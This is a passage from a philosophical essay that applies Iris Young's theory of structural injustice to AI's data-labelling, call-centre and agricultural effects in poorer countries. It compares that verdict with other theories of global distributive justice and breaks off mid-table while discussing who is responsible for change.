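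Evidence also suggests that people could change these terms. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* cites research finding that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it. McKeown gives two examples from the clothing trade. After the Rana Plaza factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, 190 brands signed a legally binding agreement on factory inspections and repairs. In Indonesia, real wages in textile, footwear and clothing factories rose by half between 1990 and 1996, under pressure from activists and minimum wage laws, and employment did not fall.

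Flanigan (2018), in *Sweatshop Regulation and Workers' Choices*, reads the Indonesian evidence differently, pointing out that the study behind it also linked higher minimum wages to a greater chance that firms would close. Both findings can be true if the surviving factories hired more people. Labelling is probably easier to move than sewing because a client needs no new factory, so better terms in Kenya alone might drive some work abroad. That risk is a reason to set standards across several countries or through the clients, but it doesn't show that the present terms are unavoidable.

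### The call-centre worker in Manila

An American bank that buys software to answer its calls does nothing unusual. The purchase saves the bank money and ends the income of the worker who used to answer them, so the bank's gain and her loss have the same cause. It is less clear whether she faces deprivation.

Suppose she receives six months' severance pay, has health insurance that does not depend on her job, and finds that local hotels want English speakers at about the same wage. Losing her job is a setback, but she still has the means to live and use her abilities. Suppose instead that she has savings for four weeks, supports her parents and two children, and discovers that every call centre in the city is buying the same software. If thousands of people are in this position and anyone could have predicted it, the definition applies. The software and the bank's motives are the same in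 both cases, so whether the definition applies depends on what work she can find and what help the government offers afterwards.

Automation could also affect people who keep their jobs, because an employer might tell them to accept lower pay or be replaced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) describes a similar argument from Marxists, who hold that a "reserve army" of unemployed people keeps wages down because anyone who refuses a bad offer is easy to replace. On this account, the unemployed make it possible for capitalists to exploit people who have jobs. Software could keep wages down in the same way, even if no one is dismissed. This is a conjecture, because the Philippine figures on revenue and hiring do not cover what employers say in wage negotiations.

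The Philippine call-centre industry was still growing in 2026, so the danger to workers there is mostly in the future. Freelancers on online marketplaces have already lost many contracts, and they seldom get severance pay. But researchers would need to know what those freelancers did next to say how many suffered deprivation and how many found other work.

### The farmer without internet access

The farmer in Malawi is probably the poorest of the three, yet her case is the hardest to fit to the definition. She and a great many others lack the means to develop their abilities, and governments and phone companies could do more to connect her. But she has lost nothing to AI. She had a small plot and no reliable forecast before chatbots existed, and she still does. If a neighbour with a smartphone now grows more maize, the gap between them has widened, but Young did not define deprivation as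 having less than someone else.

Missing out on a benefit can still be unjust. A phone company may charge prices that only people in towns can afford, or a government may have neglected rural schools for decades while it built universities for the children of officials. If such processes keep the farmer poor while giving others opportunities, Young's definition may apply to them. AI then makes an older injustice worse, because people who are offline now miss out on more than they did before. This is a weaker claim than that the AI industry's growth deprives her.

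The stronger claim would need a process that connects her position to other people's use of AI, and crop prices could be one. Suppose she sells 1,000 kilograms of maize at 30 cents a kilogram and earns $300. If AI helps large farms grow more and the price falls by a tenth, she earns $30 less because of a technology she has never used. A family that buys more maize than it sells would gain from the same fall.

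A government could also connect some farmers' gains to others' losses. If the agriculture ministry dismissed its visiting advisers because most farmers had an app, farmers without phones would lose a service they used to have.

Lin and Chen argue that research money and digital records steer medical AI towards the diseases of rich countries, which suggests another possible link. Something similar may explain why nobody has built a good advice service in the farmer's language. But showing that this process deprives her would require evidence that it drew money or skilled people away from work that would have helped her. If nobody would have done that work anyway, she has missed a benefit but borne no new burden.

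Researchers could investigate each of these links. Until they do, the farmer's greater need does not make her a better example of structural injustice in AI than the data worker, because Young's definition identifies a kind of wrong and does not rank people by need.

### Better off than what?

Defenders of AI companies may be right that the data worker is better off than she would be without AI, and her union may also be right that she is worse off than she ought to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article on exploitation uses the case of a lost hiker who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water in the desert. The sale saves her life, but at a fair price she would have kept most of the $1,000. Philosophers call such deals mutually beneficial exploitation, because both sides gain but one takes unfair advantage of the other.

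Kenyan workers received only a small share of what OpenAI paid for their labour, but that is not enough to prove exploitation, because a fair sale is hard to define. One suggestion is that the two sides should share the gain equally. In the encyclopedia's example, an hour's work is worth $10 to an employer, and the worker needs at least $2 to survive. A wage of $3 gives the employer $7 of the $8 gain, which looks unfair. But the same rule gives the wrong answer for the hiker in the desert. If she values her life at $1 million, she receives 99.9 per cent of the gain, and the rule implies that she is exploiting the man who sold her the water.

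The economist John Roemer proposed comparing whole arrangements instead of single deals. In his account, one group exploits another if the second would be better off and the first worse off in some feasible alternative, such as one where the second had a fair share of productive property. He also required that the first group dominate the second. People who disagree about which alternative is fair will still reach different conclusions, but they can see what they disagree about.

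Applying Young's definition requires comparing the worker's situation with a feasible arrangement in which people in that position would not face the threat. Young observed that when people blame someone for a harm, they usually treat the harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable state of affairs. People who judge a structure unjust question whether the normal state of affairs was acceptable. Neither the world before AI nor the worker's next-best job can therefore serve as the standard, because both contain the conditions that Young wanted to judge.

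This comparison with the past is part of the fifth test but not the second, because a worker who cannot object without risking her livelihood is subject to domination even if her last employer was worse.

It is hard to show that a reform is feasible. Suppose 100 labellers each earn $240 a month and could earn $150 elsewhere, and a reform raises their pay to $290. If ten lose their jobs, the group's total monthly income rises from $24,000 to $27,600. If 60 lose their jobs, it falls to $20,600. The total rises only if fewer than 36 lose their jobs. Anyone who proposes the reform therefore needs evidence about how clients would react and a plan for the labellers who lose their jobs.

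### Workers accept the jobs freely

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski gave the best-known defence of sweatshops in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argued that a worker's choice to take such a job deserves respect because it exercises her autonomy and expresses what she prefers among the options she has. He concluded that governments and boycott groups need a strong justification for interfering.

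Philosophers have developed a related argument, the non-worseness claim. Under this claim, hiring workers in Kenya cannot be morally worse than staying out if the company has every right to stay out and the hiring benefits both sides, has their consent and harms nobody else. Hardly anyone blames the many AI companies that employ no one in Nairobi, so it seems strange to blame one that employs people there and leaves them better off.

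According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most theorists of exploitation doubt this claim. But even if it were true, Young's verdict could still hold. The claim compares a company's hiring with its not hiring, while Young asked about the arrangement that makes a bad offer the best one available. The rules under which all the companies hire might be unjust even if people are better off with each company than without it.

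McKeown explains how people can choose a job and still be under pressure from a structure. She uses the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman's idea that a structure can force a group into a narrow range of positions while leaving each member some choice among them. Many garment workers in Dhaka moved there after they lost their land to floods, land-grabbing or corrupt deals. They could no longer farm, but each could choose between factory work, domestic service and begging. Data workers usually have better options, so the force on them is weaker.

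An experiment in Ethiopia casts doubt on the assumption that people who take a job must benefit from it. In *The impacts of industrial and entrepreneurial work on income and health*, Blattman and Dercon randomly assigned applicants at five firms to one of three groups. One was offered an industrial job, another received $300 and business training, and a control group received neither. After a year, those offered jobs earned no more than the control group, and industrial work had increased health problems. The business programme raised earnings by 33 per cent. Many applicants had taken industrial work to cope with a sudden setback.

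Innovations for Poverty Action's *Pros and cons of factory work, in new study from Ethiopia* adds that a third of those offered a job quit within a month and 77 per cent within the year. This supports Zwolinski in one way, since the workers were free to leave and most did. But it also suggests that accepting a job showed only that it looked like the best option at the time. Nobody has run the same experiment with data work, where the pay and the risks are different.

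Free choices can also produce a result that none of the workers wants. Kates (2015), in *The Ethics of Sweatshops and the Limits of Choice*, argues that the defence from choice fails even if one grants its economic and moral assumptions. According to Flanigan, part of his case is that workers may be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does best by making a choice that leaves everyone worse off when all make it. Suppose ten labellers compete for five contract renewals. If all work eight hours, each has an even chance. A labeller who adds two unpaid hours when the others don't is sure of renewal, so everybody adds them, and all ten work longer for the same even chance. A limit on hours would give them the outcome they all prefer, the same chance without the unpaid work.

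Flanigan replies that some workers may prefer longer hours to a rule that puts their jobs at risk, and that workers who deal with one another repeatedly can sometimes cooperate without a law. She opposes minimum wage and maximum hour laws for these reasons, but she thinks officials should give workers better alternatives, for example through income assistance.

The objection therefore limits which remedies are acceptable more than it undermines the conclusion that the situation is unjust. It is a good reason not to abolish data work, but few data workers want it abolished anyway. In *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*, the workers object to their conditions rather than to the work itself.

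### The poverty is older than AI

Young's definition requires a process to threaten people, which it can do by making use of a weakness it did not cause. AI can therefore meet the definition even though it rarely created the poverty involved. Kenya had unemployed graduates and Malawi had poor farmers long before ChatGPT. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025), a study of Argentina, Brazil and Venezuela, concludes that AI production thrives on economic hardship and historical inequality. The workers there adapt to foreign business hours and work in a second language to serve clients overseas.

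Profiting from someone's misfortune is not always wrong. Zwolinski imagines a builder who charges the normal price to rebuild a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from the crime but does not exploit the owner, as he would if he doubled the price because she had nowhere to sleep. The same test is useful for AI companies. A company that pays Kenyan workers what a secure person would accept for the job is like the builder who charges the normal price, but it takes advantage of them if it pays less or offers shorter contracts because they are desperate.

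Philosophers disagree about whether it matters how people became desperate. Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation requires an earlier injustice, while Robert Goodin thinks taking advantage of vulnerable people is wrong whatever made them vulnerable. Young's definition does not depend on the answer, because it concerns what current processes do.

This objection narrows the claim. AI companies may help to keep data workers insecure, but they did not create Kenya's shortage of good jobs, and it would be unfair to hold them responsible for all of it. The objection succeeds almost entirely in the farmer's case, unless someone can show a link between AI and the farmer's situation, such as falling crop prices.

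### Workers in rich countries bear burdens too

AI also harms workers in rich countries. *Where does AI come from?* reports that French data workers said they felt isolated and had nobody to learn from. In Barcelona, thousands of moderators have lost their jobs. These cases are consistent with Young's account, because she groups people by social position, which people in different countries can share. Her main example was an American tenant, and she noted that sweatshops were common in North America and Europe.

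The burdens are unequal, however. *Where does AI come from?* found that the power gap between workers and platform clients was largest in Venezuela, where contracts were highly unstable and intense competition pushed down pay.

The objection shows that the injustice is more accurately described as one against people who do insecure work for AI companies and have little to fall back on. This group includes some people in France, excludes some in Nairobi, and overlaps only partly with the global poor. There is good evidence that AI production does a structural injustice to data workers, but it is a much bigger claim to say that it does one to the global poor as a whole.

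### It is too early to judge

AI's largest effects may not have happened yet. Incomes in poor countries could rise faster than expected, and the farmer's children might have an excellent adviser on a cheap phone. A judgment based on AI's first few years could seem badly mistaken twenty years from now.

This argument is weak in the data worker's case. Her contract, pay and fear of complaining have already harmed her, and future growth would not undo that harm. Waiting can also make the arrangement harder to change. If Kenya limits outsourcing firms' liability to attract AI work, later governments will have to deal with companies that invested on those terms.

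The argument is much stronger for the call-centre worker. Because Young's definition includes the "threat" of harm, we can make a judgment before the harm occurs, but the threat has to be more than imaginable. Philippine employment would have to fall, or hiring would have to largely stop, and the people affected would have to lack other decent options. Better unemployment insurance could prevent the deprivation even if the jobs disappeared, so we cannot settle her case with a forecast about software alone.

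In the farmer's case, too, the evidence does not yet show that AI contributes to structural injustice. Researchers could start by comparing crop prices, public services and incomes in districts where AI has spread with those in similar districts where it has not. If offline farmers lose income or services as their neighbours gain, that would be the missing evidence connecting the spread of AI to the farmers' losses.

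## Would other theories of justice reach the same verdict?

Young's definition fits a data worker in Nairobi better than it fits a farmer in Malawi who has no internet access, although the farmer is probably poorer. Many philosophers would find that odd. Some judge an arrangement by what people end up with and others by how they got it, so they may judge the same facts differently from Young.

### Four ways to share the gains

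In a hypothetical world without AI, half the people are rich, with an income of 100 each, and half are poor, with an income of 10 each. With AI, nearly all the gains might go to the rich (concentrated growth), and the poor might also lose a little (concentrated growth with losses). Different rules might spread the gains more widely but make the total slightly smaller (shared growth).

| | No AI | Concentrated growth | Concentrated growth with losses | Shared growth |
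|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of each rich person | 100 | 150 | 150 | 135 |
| Income of each poor person | 10 | 11 | 9 | 18 |
| Total income of one rich and one poor person | 110 | 161 | 159 | 153 |
| Their total welfare (sum of natural logarithms) | 6.91 | 7.41 | 7.21 | 7.80 |
| Poor person's shortfall from 12 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Difference between the incomes | 90 | 139 | 141 | 117 |
| Rich income divided by poor income | 10 | 13.6 | 16.7 | 7.5 |

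In the IMF's simulation, every region gains but the gap between rich and poor countries widens, which resembles concentrated growth. The situation of freelancers who have lost contracts to chatbots may be closer to the version with losses.

Someone who cares only about total income would choose concentrated growth (161), and would prefer even the version that makes the poor poorer (159) to shared growth (153). Few philosophers defend this as a theory of justice, but anyone who judges AI only by its effect on world output relies on it. Its defenders can say that a larger total makes it possible to help everyone. If each rich person gave 7 to a poor person under concentrated growth, they would have 143 and 18, so the rich would be better off than under shared growth and the poor equally well off. But the transfer would leave the total at 161, so someone who cares only about the total has no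 reason to make it, and no world government exists to collect it.

Utilitarians add up welfare instead of money. They often measure welfare as the logarithm of money, to reflect the idea that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. On this scale, going from 10 to 20 adds as much welfare as going from 100 to 200. Shared growth then gives the highest total welfare, with 4.91 for the rich person and 2.89 for the poor one. Compared with concentrated growth, the rich person loses 0.11 and the poor person gains 0.49.

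A utilitarian may still accept losses among the poor. When a poor person's income falls from 10 to 9, her welfare falls by 0.11, but the rich person's rise from 100 to 150 adds 0.41, so total welfare is higher than without AI. The result depends on how welfare is measured. If it were minus one divided by income, which gives more weight to poverty, the world without AI would score −0.110 and concentrated growth with losses would score −0.118, so AI would have made the world worse.

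### Rawls, sufficiency and luck

Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone. They would also require fair equality of opportunity, and would allow only those economic inequalities that benefited the least advantaged. Philosophers call this last requirement the difference principle.

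Of Rawls's principles, the table can illustrate only the difference principle, because it contains only incomes. The principle ranks the arrangements by what the poor have: 18 under shared growth, 11 under concentrated growth, 10 without AI and 9 under growth with losses. Gains to the rich cannot make up for a loss to the poor. But if shared growth were impossible, the principle would favour concentrated growth over no AI. A Rawlsian who condemns concentrated growth therefore has to show that some feasible arrangement would do more for the poor.

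Sufficientarians care whether everyone has enough. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, who describes the aim as ensuring that "no one falls below a certain minimal threshold". If a decent life requires 12, only shared growth meets this standard. But the verdict depends heavily on the threshold. At 10.5, concentrated growth would be just as acceptable as shared growth, and at 20 all four arrangements would fail. Once the poor have enough, a sufficientarian has no objection to the rich pulling further ahead.

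Luck egalitarians object when people are worse off than others through no fault of their own. If the two groups differ only in where they were born, luck egalitarians would consider the whole income gap between them unfair. Shared growth has the lowest income ratio, but its income gap is 117, compared with 90 without AI. Someone who cared only about the gap would have to prefer the world without AI, where everyone is poorer. Luck egalitarians can avoid this conclusion by also caring about how well off people are.

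Luck egalitarians would also judge the gap differently if the poor had had the same opportunities and chosen to work less. The review essay *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice* explains that Young thought it a mistake to separate choice from circumstance in this way, because she believed the two were too closely intertwined. A graduate in Manila who takes a call-centre job instead of training as a nurse has made a choice, but foreign clients and local employers decided which jobs she could choose from. Luck egalitarians can reply that the distinction is worth making even if it is hard to draw, but they would still need to say how much of her later loss is her own responsibility.

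### Nozick's question about history

Robert Nozick would have refused to rank the four arrangements from these figures. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired without wronging anyone or received through voluntary exchange or gifts. In his view, theft and fraud call for correction, but an unequal result does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013), he thought a state that respects property rights cannot also make incomes follow a pattern, such as equality.

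Suppose the rich reached 150 by selling a translation program to willing customers, and human translators fell from 10 to 9 because they lost customers. Nozick would see no injustice, since the translators never had a right to those customers' business. But if the rich reached 135 partly by withholding wages from people who labelled data, he would demand correction, even though the poor had risen to 18.

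Nozick's theory does not always favour the rich. Barry and Valentini point out in *Egalitarian challenges to global egalitarianism* that today's distribution of opportunities grew out of a history that included much oppression and exploitation. If present wealth depends on stolen land or forced labour, Nozick's principles require somebody to put that right. But it is hard to work out who owes what to whom after several generations, and the countries with the best claims to compensation may not be the poorest.

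Some libertarians argue from consequences as well as from rights. The philosophers Bas van der Vossen and Jason Brennan argue that more economic freedom around the world would help the poor more than attempts to reduce inequality would. If they are right, a utilitarian has reason to support the same policies. But their prediction could be wrong even if Nozick is right about property.

### What the numbers leave out for Young

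To apply Young's definition to the table, we would need to know more about how the two groups are connected. The poor would be dominated if they earned their 18 from one company that dismisses anyone who complains, but not if they earned it under secure contracts that they helped to negotiate.

McKeown, in *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, uses Rainer Forst's distinction between theories about what people have and theories about how others treat them. She thinks Young exaggerated Rawls's neglect of how people are treated, because Rawls gave an important place to equal liberties and the social conditions for self-respect. But Rawls looked mainly to institutions to secure justice, while Young also examined the habits and attitudes that keep some people in subordinate positions.

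The numbers are still useful as evidence. A fall from 10 to 9 could help to show deprivation if it means that a family can no longer pay school fees. But the size of the gap alone does not show whether a case meets Young's definition, because even a small gap may meet it if one group controls the other's livelihood.

### Does justice stop at the border?

Rawls thought it mattered greatly whether the two groups in the example lived in the same country or in different ones. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he proposed eight principles for relations between countries, none of which limits economic inequality as such. They do require countries to honour human rights and to help "burdened" societies that cannot sustain a decent government on their own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this duty to help has a target and a cut-off point. Once the poor country can govern itself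 decently, the rich country has no duty to share its growth, even if the rich country has 150 and the poor one 11.

Rawls believed that a country's prosperity depends mainly on its political culture and institutions. He also thought that countries should live with the results of their own decisions about saving, education and population. One problem is that he accepted some undemocratic governments as decent, so people may end up poor because of policies they had no vote on. AI adds another problem, because a country could educate its people well and still lose its main export industry to software developed abroad.

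David Miller limits the full demands of social justice for a different reason. He thinks members of a nation have special obligations to one another. He accepts some principles of global justice but considers them weaker than those that apply within a nation. Young reports that when Miller saw globalisation weakening states, he suggested that social justice might be an idea "whose time is past", rather than concluding that justice should extend across borders.

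Thomas Nagel goes further than Miller, arguing that justice applies only where a sovereign power forces people to obey rules and acts in their name. Elsewhere people still have humanitarian duties, but *Global Justice and Two Kinds of Liberalism* explains that these require meeting basic needs and do not depend on comparing what people have. If basic needs cost 12, Nagel could support raising a foreigner's income from 11 to 12, but would not call the remaining gap unjust.

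Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge used Rawls's own ideas to reach the opposite conclusion. Rawls thought that the class a person is born into should not determine her prospects, and nobody chooses her nationality either. Beitz argued that world trade is a system of cooperation, so people choosing fair principles should not know which country they belong to. The difference principle would then apply to the whole world and require shared growth even if the two groups lived on different continents.

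The philosopher Brian Barry, an early critic of this argument, replied that trade alone does not create such demanding duties. Prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons over long distances, and the spice trade connected Europe with Asia, but hardly anyone thinks this made the traders members of one society. Other critics argue that a state has a special duty to justify inequalities to its citizens because it forces them to obey the laws about property, contracts and taxes that produce those inequalities.

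Christian Barry and Laura Valentini argue that these critics have to show both that a certain feature of states is what makes inequality unjust and that the world economy lacks it. They think the argument from coercion fails on the second point. Border guards use force against foreigners, and countries that stay out of the main trade agreements can face ruinous consequences. Immigration controls also lower wages in poor countries, because workers who cannot leave compete for jobs at home. A Kenyan data worker is therefore subject to American coercion even if she has never left Nairobi. Barry and Valentini also reject Nagel's condition that a government must claim to act in people's name, since it would excuse rulers who impose their will without offering any justification.

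Both sides can find some evidence in the rules for AI, because there is a good deal of global rule-making but nothing like a world state. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) cites a Council of Europe count in which international organisations were responsible for 166 AI governance initiatives between 2015 and 2021, and national authorities for 154. But no central body governs AI worldwide, and some of the best-known international documents, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, are not binding.

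Pogge later argued that rich countries also harm the poor through the rules they impose. Under one such rule, whoever controls a country can sell its resources and borrow money in its name, even if they seized power by force. A supplier to chip makers may then legally buy minerals from a government that robs its own citizens. Critics reply that geography and domestic politics also cause poverty, and they dispute the baseline Pogge uses to judge that these rules cause harm.

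### Why Young put social connection first

Young thought that all people deserve basic moral respect, but that obligations of justice depend on more than being human, so people do not have identical obligations to everyone else. She denied that these obligations depend on sharing a state, because borders have more to do with past power than with moral right.

Young's own argument starts with people who trade, work or compete with one another. Their actions affect the conditions in which others live, which leads to conflicts and inequalities of power. People then want political institutions to deal with those problems. The institutions are means of meeting obligations that already exist, which is why Young wrote that "social connection is prior to political institutions". She meant morally prior, though not always earlier in time. O'Neill likewise bases obligations on the fact that people's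 plans rely on what distant strangers do.

If a village diverts all the water from a river, the people downstream have a complaint even if no water board exists yet, and that complaint is a reason to create one. On Young's view, a labeller in Nairobi can similarly object to the terms set by an American client even though there is no world government.

Her opponents can accept this and still deny that the villages must equalise their harvests. The people downstream are entitled to fair terms for sharing the water, but not necessarily to equal incomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a similar point about the World Trade Organization. If it imposes harmful policies on poor countries, it should stop, and that conclusion doesn't depend on a principle of global equality.

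This reply weakens Beitz's argument more than Young's. Beitz's argument requires economic cooperation to be enough to make the whole difference principle apply, while Young's definition counts domination and deprivation as unjust but does not require equal incomes. But Young's argument does not settle exactly what fair terms are. Most people would agree that they rule out forced labour, but it is harder to say whether they rule out a three-month contract.

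Other philosophers think justice requires no social connection. Simon Caney imagines a rich society and a poor one that know about each other but have no contact. He sees no reason why someone in the rich society should be entitled to more than an equally able and needy person in the poor one. Michael Blake offers an opposing example, in which the island of Atlantis rises from the sea into a perfectly just world and its inhabitants turn out to be richer than everyone else because they own some diamonds. It seems strange that discovering them should make the world unjust. But Blake's example is persuasive partly because nobody outside Atlantis is in need. If people elsewhere were starving, many readers would probably think the Atlanteans should share.

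### Five arguments that everyone has a claim to benefit

Gabriel, who works at Google DeepMind, and Kasirzadeh try not to rely on any single theory. They argue in five ways that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They apply this claim only to technologies that are transformational and highly beneficial, so it may not cover AI if AI proves disappointing.

**Human rights.** The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) includes a right to share in the benefits of science. Latin American delegates championed this right because they thought economic development depended on access to science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that if a technology is the only way, or the best practical way, to secure essentials such as health care, people who lack those essentials have a claim to the technology. They accept that AI is not yet necessary for most basic rights, and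 that the claim ends once people have the essentials. If the essentials require 12, the claim would raise the poor from 11 to 12 but not to 18.

**Beneficence** is the duty to do good. Strict consequentialists hold that everyone must always bring about the best possible result, which many philosophers consider too demanding. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore use a weaker principle, that people should do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice from them. AI is very expensive to build, but they reply that the cost is small relative to the possible benefit.

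That reply makes the weaker principle much more demanding than it first sounds. In the worked example, moving from concentrated to shared growth costs the rich 10 per cent of their income and raises the poor's income by 64 per cent. A 10 per cent loss may be minor compared with that gain, but few people would call it minor if it came out of their own salary. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that some philosophers count the absolute cost, and say that this view needs further study.

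**Birthplace.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh consider such differences unfair and argue that technology is a powerful way to reduce them. This argument applies even to people who are not desperately poor. They concede that many people who call the differences unfair still doubt they have a duty to remove them. To critics who ask why the poor should receive technology instead of money, they reply that rich countries are not making the necessary transfers, so those who control the technology may have to act.

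AI depends on centuries of work by people such as the mathematicians Leibniz and Boole, and on teachers, miners and taxpayers today. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that its developers should give something back. Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public benefit need not pay for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies actively collect knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it.

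It is less clear that everyone has contributed. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit that the argument may not cover young children or people on remote islands unless humanity owns natural resources in common. They add that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the practical solution is to benefit everyone. But the difficulty of measuring contributions does not prove that everyone made one, and contributors could still claim very unequal shares.

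**Global institutions.** Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that principles of justice apply to the world economy, and argue that it fails even fairly modest standards. They cite trade rules that protect industries in rich countries, the difficulty of holding multinational companies liable for what they do abroad, and Young's account of structural injustice. Anyone who agrees with Nagel will reject this argument, but may still accept the one from human rights.

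The arguments are stronger together because one may apply where another does not. A farmer in Malawi may have contributed little to the knowledge behind AI, but she has unmet needs and was unlucky in where she was born. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh do not say they have settled how much anyone should receive, and they accept that other moral considerations may outweigh the claim in a particular case.

They also treat a claim to benefit from AI as separate from a claim to a say in governing it. An AI company could therefore give its labellers free software and a yearly bonus and still dominate them.

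### The inventor's counterclaim

Inventors and investors can object that they took the risks and did the work, so the rewards are theirs. Some of the five arguments support this objection. The article of the Universal Declaration that gives everyone a share in science also protects authors' interests. A luck egalitarian may think that people deserve what they gain through effort, and an argument based on contributions implies that people who contribute more should get more.

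Gabriel and Kasirzadeh agree that inventors should receive a fair return, perhaps a large one. They reject only the claim to exclusive benefit. They ask how one person, by inventing something, could give everyone else a duty to keep away from it, especially when many others helped make the invention possible. They also note that luck plays a part in discovery, as it did when Alexander Fleming found penicillin in a stray Petri dish.

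Nozick answered part of this by arguing that a researcher who makes a new drug and sells it only on his own terms does not worsen anyone's position, because the drug would not exist without him. This is a serious point about a lone inventor, but it is weaker when others would soon have made the same discovery. The Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn, for example, independently developed a device similar to the Chamberlens' secret forceps and demonstrated it in 1723. Several companies now build similar AI models, so it is hard to argue that the world would lack the technology if any one of them did not exist.

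The inventor's most practical argument is that companies might stop investing if they expected to keep none of the profits, leaving the poor with 10 instead of 11. Even someone who cares only about the poor should therefore let investors keep some of the gains. But this justifies only the reward needed to get companies to invest. If they would still build AI under rules that left the rich with 135 and the poor with 18, the need for incentives doesn't justify leaving the poor with 11.

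### Where the theories agree and where they part

Shared growth is better than no AI on every measure in the table except the difference between the incomes, and better than concentrated growth on every measure except total income and the income of the rich. Utilitarians, Rawlsians, sufficientarians and luck egalitarians therefore all have reason to support shared growth if it is feasible and the two groups belong to one society. Nozick would support it only if it came about without violating anyone's property rights.

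The theories disagree more about concentrated growth, which is closer to what the IMF's model predicts. A utilitarian would welcome it as better than a world without AI, though not as the best outcome available. Rawls would object to it within a single country if the poor could do better, but might accept it between two countries with decent governments. A luck egalitarian would object to the wider gap, even though the poor had gained.

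The theories divide differently over the data worker. If her employer withholds wages or forces her to work, all of them give some reason to condemn it. If it pays her on time but keeps her on three-month contracts, Nozick would see a voluntary exchange. A sufficientarian would ask whether she earns enough. Sama's lowest salary in 2025 was about 11 per cent below an estimated living wage for rural Kericho, so she might earn too little by that standard, but a modest pay rise would fix this. Young would not consider the rise enough, because the worker would still be afraid to complain.

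The farmer has a stronger claim than the data worker if claims depend on need or bad luck. Caney would not require her to have any connection to an AI company, and Nagel could support humanitarian help without calling her situation unjust. Nozick would require evidence that somebody had wronged her or taken what was hers. Young would need evidence of a link between the AI industry and the farmer's poverty before blaming the industry for it.

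## Who is responsible for changing the arrangement, and how?

Several parties contribute to a Nairobi labeller's fear of losing her next contract. Her employer wrote the three-month contract, an AI developer wanted a workforce that could shrink quickly, Kenya's government allows such contracts, and customers around the world use the product. Each can say the others contribute more. Young thought the usual way of assigning responsibility was useful but not sufficient in such cases, so she proposed another to supplement it.

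### When blame is appropriate

Young called the usual approach the liability model. It holds an agent, which can be a person, a company or a government, responsible for a harm because that agent's own conduct caused it. As Young describes it, the conduct must normally have been voluntary, and the agent must have known enough about the situation. Strict liability is an exception. It can make an owner pay for accidental damage that her property does to a neighbour's property, even if she could not have prevented it.

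Young kept this model for managers who break labour law and governments that fail to enforce it. Pressure from a client may explain why a contractor withheld wages, but the workers still have a right to the money. The Kenyan moderators rely on this model in their lawsuits, in which a court must decide whether particular companies broke the law.

But a court can do little about a contractor that obeys every law and lets short contracts expire. It might also compensate one group of moderators and leave the next group on the same contracts.

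### The five features of Young's model

Young proposed the social connection model for these cases. Under this model, everyone who contributes to an unjust structure shares a forward-looking responsibility to change it. This responsibility is more like a teacher's for her pupils than a thief's for a theft, and having it does not imply that a person has done wrong. Young listed five features that distinguish the model from liability.

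Young argued that holding some people responsible for a structural injustice does not absolve the others who contribute to it, whereas a trial that finds one suspect guilty usually clears the rest. Even if a court convicted the thugs who beat clothing workers and the managers who hired them, the brands that sold the clothes would still have a responsibility to improve conditions. Likewise, a verdict against Sama would not settle what its former clients ought to do.

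Under Young's model, people question the background conditions that they would take for granted under the liability model. In the clothing trade, she pointed to high unemployment, which makes workers compliant, and to brands that focus more on advertising than on factories. In AI, people often think of labelling as temporary project work, which makes short contracts seem natural even for someone who has done the job for eight years.

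**Responsibility in Young's sense is forward-looking.** A robbery is over by the time of the trial, but a system of short contracts will leave workers with the same fear next year. Young still thought people should study the past, mainly to learn how a structure works rather than to find culprits.

**Responsibility is shared.** Young adopted the philosopher Larry May's distinction between collective and shared responsibility. A company can be collectively responsible for something even if no individual employee is. Shared responsibility belongs to each person, although nobody can measure exactly how much each one contributed. An engineer at an AI company therefore cannot leave the matter entirely to the company.

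**People can meet this responsibility only through collective action.** One user who cancels a chatbot subscription will not lengthen anyone's contract. She would have to work with others, for example by persuading large customers to demand better terms. In the 2003 lecture, Young had instead listed the feature that people have considerable discretion over how they carry out the responsibility. They have this discretion because a responsibility, unlike a duty, sets an outcome to aim for without specifying what to do.

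### Deciding what each agent should do

Most people in rich countries are connected in some way to the workers who make their clothes, phones, coffee and software. Critics say Young's model therefore makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. In a 2004 article, Young replied that we should not reduce the demands of justice just because they make us anxious. But she accepted that no one can act on every injustice, and gave priority to widespread and lasting violations of basic rights.

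She also suggested parameters, or considerations, for deciding where to put one's effort. A summary of one of her talks by Carnegie Council lists four:

- **Power** is the capacity to influence the process that produces the injustice.
- **Privilege** is the advantage that someone gets from the structure. Young thought privileged people had a special responsibility because they could adapt to change without serious hardship.
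- **Interest** is a stake in changing the structure or in keeping it as it is.
- **Collective ability** is access to groups that can already organise people, such as unions, churches and professional associations.

Young's 2003 list has connection instead of collective ability, and her 2004 article names only connection, power and privilege. She used "connection" to mean a link that a person can trace between an injustice and their own workplace, city or church. Since a connection is what makes someone responsible, it is less useful for comparing agents who already have one.

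Applied to the labeller's situation, the four later parameters give roughly these results.

| Agent | Power | Privilege | Interest in change | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | High, through prices and contracts | High | Weak, apart from its reputation | Can set standards with other developers |
| Outsourcing contractor | Some over daily conditions, little over prices | Moderate | Mixed | Trade associations |
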